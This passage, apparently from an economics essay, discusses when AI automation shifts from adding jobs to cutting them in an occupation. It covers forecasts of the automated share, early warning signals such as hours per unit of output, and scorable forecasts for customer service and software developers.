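Firms may also stop automating before machines do everything. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* examines 420 tasks that involve computer vision and finds that the last gains in accuracy are disproportionately expensive. If each firm has to pay for its own system, the work worth automating accounts for only about 11 percent of the wages for these tasks, and most of it is worth automating only partly. The share is much larger if one system serves every firm. Language models are sold that way, so the 11 percent figure is probably a poor guide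 to office work.

Whether firms can avoid the crossover by stopping automation early depends on why they stop. If they stop because the next task is too expensive to automate, they have already passed the crossover, and stopping only limits the job losses. But if a law requires a person to do the remaining work, firms may have to stop while further automation would still add jobs.

### From an automated share to a date

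Turning *a*\* into a date requires a forecast of how fast the automated share, *a*, will rise. For *a* to rise, AI has to become capable of the work, firms have to adopt it, and they have to reorganise jobs so that the time saved is not lost in checking and handovers. A rough estimate of *a* is the product of three shares. If AI could do 60 percent of an occupation's work, firms with half of the output used it, and those firms achieved half of the possible saving, *a* would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Even if each share rose to 80 percent, *a* would be only 51 percent.

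The three can advance at very different speeds. Chicago Booth Review cites research that people have taken up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Despite fast adoption, code review absorbed most of the gain at the 718 firms that Chen and Stratton studied.

If *a* is 15 percent now and rises by 3 to 9 points a year, a crossover at 50 percent is 4 to 12 years away. If the crossover could be anywhere from 17 to 72 percent, as in the example with an uncertain ε, it could be anywhere from about two months to 19 years away.

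Rival technologies need a separate forecast because they affect the number of customers and ε. An app that lets clients do the work themselves could cut employment at any value of *a*.

### Whether the growth phase will be short or long

The growth phase may be short because AI improves and spreads quickly. A better model can reach every firm that uses it within days, whereas banks took decades to install cash machines. The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided doubled between March and October 2026. If *a* rises that fast, customers have little time to find new uses for a cheaper service before machines do most of the work.

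Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, when about 35 people worked there. He believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of that work (Furman, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, 2026). To keep employing 35 people, the council would have to produce 3.5 times as much, and a president may not want that many briefings.

The argument for a long growth phase is that automating one task exposes another that people still have to do. When AI writes code quickly, people spend their time reviewing it, and when it drafts an audit, someone still has to sign it. Furman expects junior staff at the National Economic Council to be safer than many senior economists at the Council of Economic Advisers, which he once chaired. The two councils hire similar people, but the junior staff spend much of their time running meetings and building coalitions.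 BLS notes that technology has historically changed occupations gradually because employers need time to work out how to use it.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can also remove the bottlenecks. It may well learn to review code, and companies have a strong incentive to make it do so. But it cannot take legal responsibility for an audit unless the law changes. The case for a short phase is therefore stronger for routine writing, analysis and programming than for work where a licence or a court requires a person. The historical evidence for gradual change deserves some weight, but it comes from technologies that people took up more slowly than generative AI.

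Bottlenecks can prolong job growth only in occupations where automation adds jobs. Where demand is too inelastic for that, as it probably is in customer service, bottlenecks slow the decline instead, so slow automation is not evidence that an occupation will grow.

### Signs that an occupation is turning

Detecting a crossover soon after it happens is easier than forecasting it, because analysts can measure output and working hours instead of predicting them. Official headcounts don't help much, because they come out late and population growth can keep them rising for years after the crossover. BLS published its occupational figures for May 2025 in May 2026.

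The table lists other signals in the order they are likely to appear. Nobody has measured how often each one gives a false alarm, so the ratings are judgements based on the cases of translators, tellers, freelancers and young office workers.

| Signal | How early | Risk of a false alarm | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use AI to do the work themselves | Earliest | High | They may never have paid for that work |
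| Hours per unit of output fall | Early | High alone, low with output | Employment can still grow if sales rise enough |
| Price falls | Early to middle | High alone | Customers may buy much more, or quality may have changed |
| Junior vacancies fall | Middle | High | Interest rates and past over-hiring have the same effect |
| Output stops keeping pace with the fall in hours per unit | Middle | Low to moderate | A recession can reduce output |
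| Total headcount falls | Last | Moderate | Trade, recessions and retirements also reduce it |

The most informative signal combines hours per unit with output, because multiplying the two gives total hours worked. Suppose the time accountants spend on a set of accounts falls by 12 percent in two years, and their firms prepare 9 percent more sets. Total hours have then fallen by about 4 percent, since output would have had to grow by 13.6 percent to keep them level. If growth in the number of businesses would have raised output by 3 percent anyway, automation has reduced hours by about 7 percent. Two or three such periods in a row would be good evidence of a crossover, if the quality and difficulty of the work had not changed.

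Prices help explain the result. If accounting fees fell by 8 percent and automation brought in 6 percent more work, the price elasticity of demand (ε) is roughly 0.7, and lower fees are unlikely to bring in enough work to save the jobs. If fees did not fall, firms may be keeping the savings, and competition could still lower fees and bring growth later. Few statistical agencies collect prices, output and hours for the same white-collar service, but accounting and call-centre software already records much of this information.

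Even a fairly good signal will often give false alarms if crossovers are rare. Suppose one exposed occupation in ten passes its crossover in a given period, and a signal detects 80 percent of these cases but also goes off in 20 percent of the others. Only 31 percent of its alarms are then correct. When two such signals go off together, and their errors are independent, they are correct 64 percent of the time. Junior vacancies and total vacancies would be a poor pair because higher interest rates reduce both, so it would be better to pair junior vacancies with hours per unit.

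### What a testable forecast would look like

A forecast can be scored only if it specifies an occupation, a date, a measure of employment, a path to compare that measure with, and a probability. The table gives two examples. The probabilities are rough judgements, and anyone with better data should revise them.

| | Customer service representatives | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2029, with results due in 2030 | May 2029, with results due in 2030 |
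| Measure | US employment in the BLS survey of employers | The same |
| Comparison path | The occupation keeps its May 2025 share of all jobs | The same |
| Event | Employment is at least 10% below the path | Employment is below the path |
| Probability | 70% | 40% |

The first forecast differs sharply from the official one. BLS projects that customer service employment will fall 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, which implies a fall of about 8 percent relative to total employment. Customer service lost roughly a tenth of its share of US jobs between 2018 and 2024, so a fall of 10 percent in four years would require only a moderate acceleration. A forecast of a much steeper fall should start from a lower probability, because Handel found that only 15 percent of occupations shrank by a quarter or more per decade between 1999 and 2018.

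Whether a forecast proves correct can depend on how employment is measured. The survey of employers leaves out the self-employed, who account for nearly all of the recent fall in employment among interpreters and translators, so a forecast for that occupation should use a count that includes them. The forecaster should also say in advance how the forecast will be judged if the government redefines the occupation, as it did for many occupations in its 2010 and 2018 classifications.

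Both examples predict headcount, which could fall because work moves abroad, so a forecast of the crossover has to predict something else. For customer service, it could predict that between 2027 and 2029 the hours agents spend per customer problem will fall by more than enough to offset any growth in problems per customer. Call centres would have to agree on what counts as a problem and report the hours of agents abroad as well as at home.

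A simple way to score the result is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so the same person would have to make forecasts for many occupations. Even thirty occupations would amount to far fewer than thirty independent tests, because a single surprise in AI progress could make most of the forecasts wrong in the same direction.
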